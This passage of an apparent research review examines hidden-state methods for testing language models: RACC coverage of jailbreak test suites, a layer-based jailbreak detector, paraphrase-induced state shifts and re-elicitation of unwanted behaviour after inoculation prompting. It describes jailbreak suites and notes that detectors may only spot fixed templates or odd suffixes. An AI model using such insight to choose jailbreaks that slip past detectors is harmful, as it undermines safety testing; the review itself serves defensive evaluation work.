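3. For each test prompt x, compute its value along each direction vⱼ.

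fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the prompt's hidden state in that layer, and the dot means multiplying corresponding entries and adding the products. The method then computes six kinds of coverage from these values and averages them over the four layers.

| Criterion | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Safety feature | Directions with a value above 5 for at least one prompt |
| Top-k | Directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
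| Intensity | Sections reached, with each direction's range divided into ten |
| Cluster | Groups of similar calibration prompts, out of 32, that are nearest to at least one test prompt |
| Pair | Pairs of directions that both exceed 2.5 for the same prompt |
| Boundary | Groups for which some test prompt is nearest to the group's centre but more than 8 away from it |

Each count is divided by its maximum. A prompt that drives 24 directions above 2.5, for example, covers 276 of the 2,016 possible pairs, or 14%.

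Wei and colleagues want coverage to rise when successful jailbreaks are added to a test suite, but not when rewordings or harmless prompts are added. They tested this on three models with seven billion parameters (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5), using two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They added new harmful prompts, rewordings, harmless prompts or successful jailbreaks to a basic test suite, using the same number in each case. The table shows the relative rise in coverage, averaged over the three models and either the six RACC criteria or five neuron-level measures.

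| Prompts added | SorryBench: RACC | SorryBench: neurons | ORBench: RACC | ORBench: neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | 5.82% | 8.75% | 11.02% | 7.90% |
| Rewordings | 1.74% | 7.77% | 6.74% | 21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.76% | 21.56% | 2.68% | 43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.67% | 9.60% | 17.89% | 12.89% |

RACC clearly does better at ignoring harmless prompts, but it is less good at ignoring rewordings, which on ORBench still added 61% as much coverage as new prompts did. The neuron average also exaggerates the contrast, because it is dominated by two measures based on each layer's most active neurons. Adding harmless prompts to the ORBench suite raised these two measures by 83% and 84% from very low starting values, but raised plain neuron coverage by only 0.07%, because it was already close to 100%.

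The effect of successful jailbreaks is less certain. For Vicuna on SorryBench with the default settings, the main results show a rise of 7.63% for jailbreaks and 7.62% for new prompts. With the same settings, a later experiment on calibration size shows 10.20% and 5.76%, and one on the number of directions shows 7.94% and 7.65%. The advantage of jailbreaks evidently depends on which prompts happen to be in the suite. The largest model tested, a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, had a clear gap on SorryBench (5.88% against 3.25%) but almost none on ORBench (5.14% against 5.04%).

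The directions also probably do not represent harmfulness. All the calibration prompts are harmful, so subtracting their average removes what they have in common. The remaining directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, for instance in topic. Wei and colleagues could label several directions with topics such as deception or violence. In one suite, the prompt that raised pair coverage most, by the 276 pairs mentioned above, was a harmless question about protecting data. The harmless prompts in the main test came from a separate collection of general instructions, so they were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. Harmless questions about the same topics as the harmful prompts would be a harder test.

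The choice of calibration prompts also limits what RACC can measure. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories of harm and tested it on two others, coverage was 25% lower than when the categories matched. They interpret this as evidence that RACC measures specific concepts. A test suite with many prompts about a new kind of harm may therefore get a low score.

RACC comes closest to predicting failures in an experiment on choosing jailbreak attempts from a pool in which 70% had failed. Wei and colleagues ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage they would add. After half the batches, the combined RACC score had selected 110 successful attempts on average, compared with 89 for the neuron measures. That is a useful gain, but they did not compare RACC with random selection or with a score based on the model's outputs.

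### Normal and abnormal queries, layer by layer

RACC always reads the middle layers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, instead searched for the layers where normal queries and attacks differ most. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat 100 normal queries and 100 attacks and counted the neurons with values above 0.2 in each layer's attention part, which mixes information between tokens, and in its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. They divided the count for attacks by the count for normal queries. The ratio stayed close to 1 in many layers, but in a few layers the attacks activated far more neurons.

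They built a detector on this result. It ranks layers by how much the average activations for normal and abnormal inputs differ in direction, keeps the top eighth to half of them, and trains a small classifier on the last token's activations. On four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it detected jailbreaks with an average accuracy of 97.43%.

This accuracy mostly shows that the two kinds of text are easy to separate. The normal queries came from an ordinary instruction dataset, while many of the attacks had fixed templates or strings of odd characters at the end. In nearly all configurations, the detector caught every instance of one attack that used a complex but fixed template. A classifier given only the length and wording of each query might also have done well. The labels describe the type of query, so the results don't show whether the detector can distinguish a successful attack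 from one that the model would refuse.

The test on false statements has a similar limitation. Zhou and colleagues appended a correct or a false answer from a dataset to each question, so the model did not generate the false answers itself. On three datasets that also supplied background facts contradicting the false answers, most configurations were more than 85% accurate. On TruthfulQA, which supplied no such facts, the version that counted active neurons was only slightly better than guessing, and the version that used their values averaged 68% accuracy.

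### How far a paraphrase moves the hidden state

For images, NSS selects tests by the change in activations between an input and its altered copy. There seems to be no established equivalent for language models that selects prompts by how far a paraphrase moves their hidden states. *Hallucination-R1* comes close. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with generating paraphrases that make a model's factual answers inconsistent, and includes an analysis of the last token's state in layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters. The analysis measures the distance between the original question and its paraphrase, then the distance between the same two questions with the model's answers attached, and subtracts the first from the second:

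Δ = d(questions with answers) − d(questions alone)

Δ was mostly positive for paraphrases that caused failures and close to zero or negative for harmless ones. But calculating Δ requires both answers, so the tester still has to generate them. Different answers also make the texts with answers attached differ more, which would tend to raise Δ even if the hidden states of the questions alone contained no sign of the failure.

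A large shift may also have little to do with the task. *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (2026) reports how far adding test cases to a programming problem moved the last token's hidden state in Qwen3.6. On one set of problems, the average cosine distance (a measure of the change in direction) was 0.0185 for the original tests and 0.0386 for irrelevant ones. Ranking prompts by the size of the shift would put those with irrelevant tests first.

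Conversely, a prompt that fails can look the same in an intermediate layer as one that succeeds. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes giving Llama-3.2-3B five wordings of an instruction to count repeated tokens. The right answer was 10. The original wording produced 14, two others produced 8, and two produced 10. Yet the number that could be read from the state entering layer 26 was 10 for both the original wording and one of the successful ones. A tester who compared only this number could not have told that one of these two prompts would fail.

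Comparing hidden states along chosen directions, as RACC does, can make the comparison less sensitive to wording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests this on answers instead of prompts, using 817 questions and layer 20 of Qwen2-7B. In directions chosen to separate correct answers from wrong ones, the variance between correct and wrong answers was 17 times the variance between five wordings of the same answer. This is partly because the directions were chosen to separate correct answers from wrong ones, and because the rewordings only added phrases such as "Simply put" to the original answer. Still, a classifier trained on the original answers reached an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions.

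### Predicting the model's own mistakes

These experiments didn't include the largest current models. Ren and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, Wei and colleagues up to 13 billion, and Zhou and colleagues up to 70 billion. Testing the largest models is difficult both because of their size and because companies that offer a model only through an online interface usually don't reveal its hidden states.

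Predictions from hidden states are useful to a tester only if they improve on predictions from the prompt alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the two. In predicting whether an answer would be correct, a classifier that used the hidden state was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best one that used features of the prompt, such as its words and difficulty category. This difference is within the experiment's noise. For obscure facts, the hidden-state classifier was 2.5 points less accurate. It did better at predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or make something up, beating a classifier based on the prompt's words by 7.4 points. The paper explains that refusing is the model's own decision, so the hidden state must contain it, whereas correctness also depends on facts about the world that the model may not represent.

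That would make hidden states more useful for finding unwanted behaviour than for finding factual errors. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this. In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples of an unwanted behaviour with an instruction to produce it, so that the behaviour should not appear without the instruction. Other instructions can still bring it back. The experiments compare hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and average the similarity over many questions. They measure the behaviour on different questions, so shared question content cannot explain the correlation between similarity and behaviour. A tester who already knows one instruction that triggers the behaviour could use these similarities to decide which others to try first.
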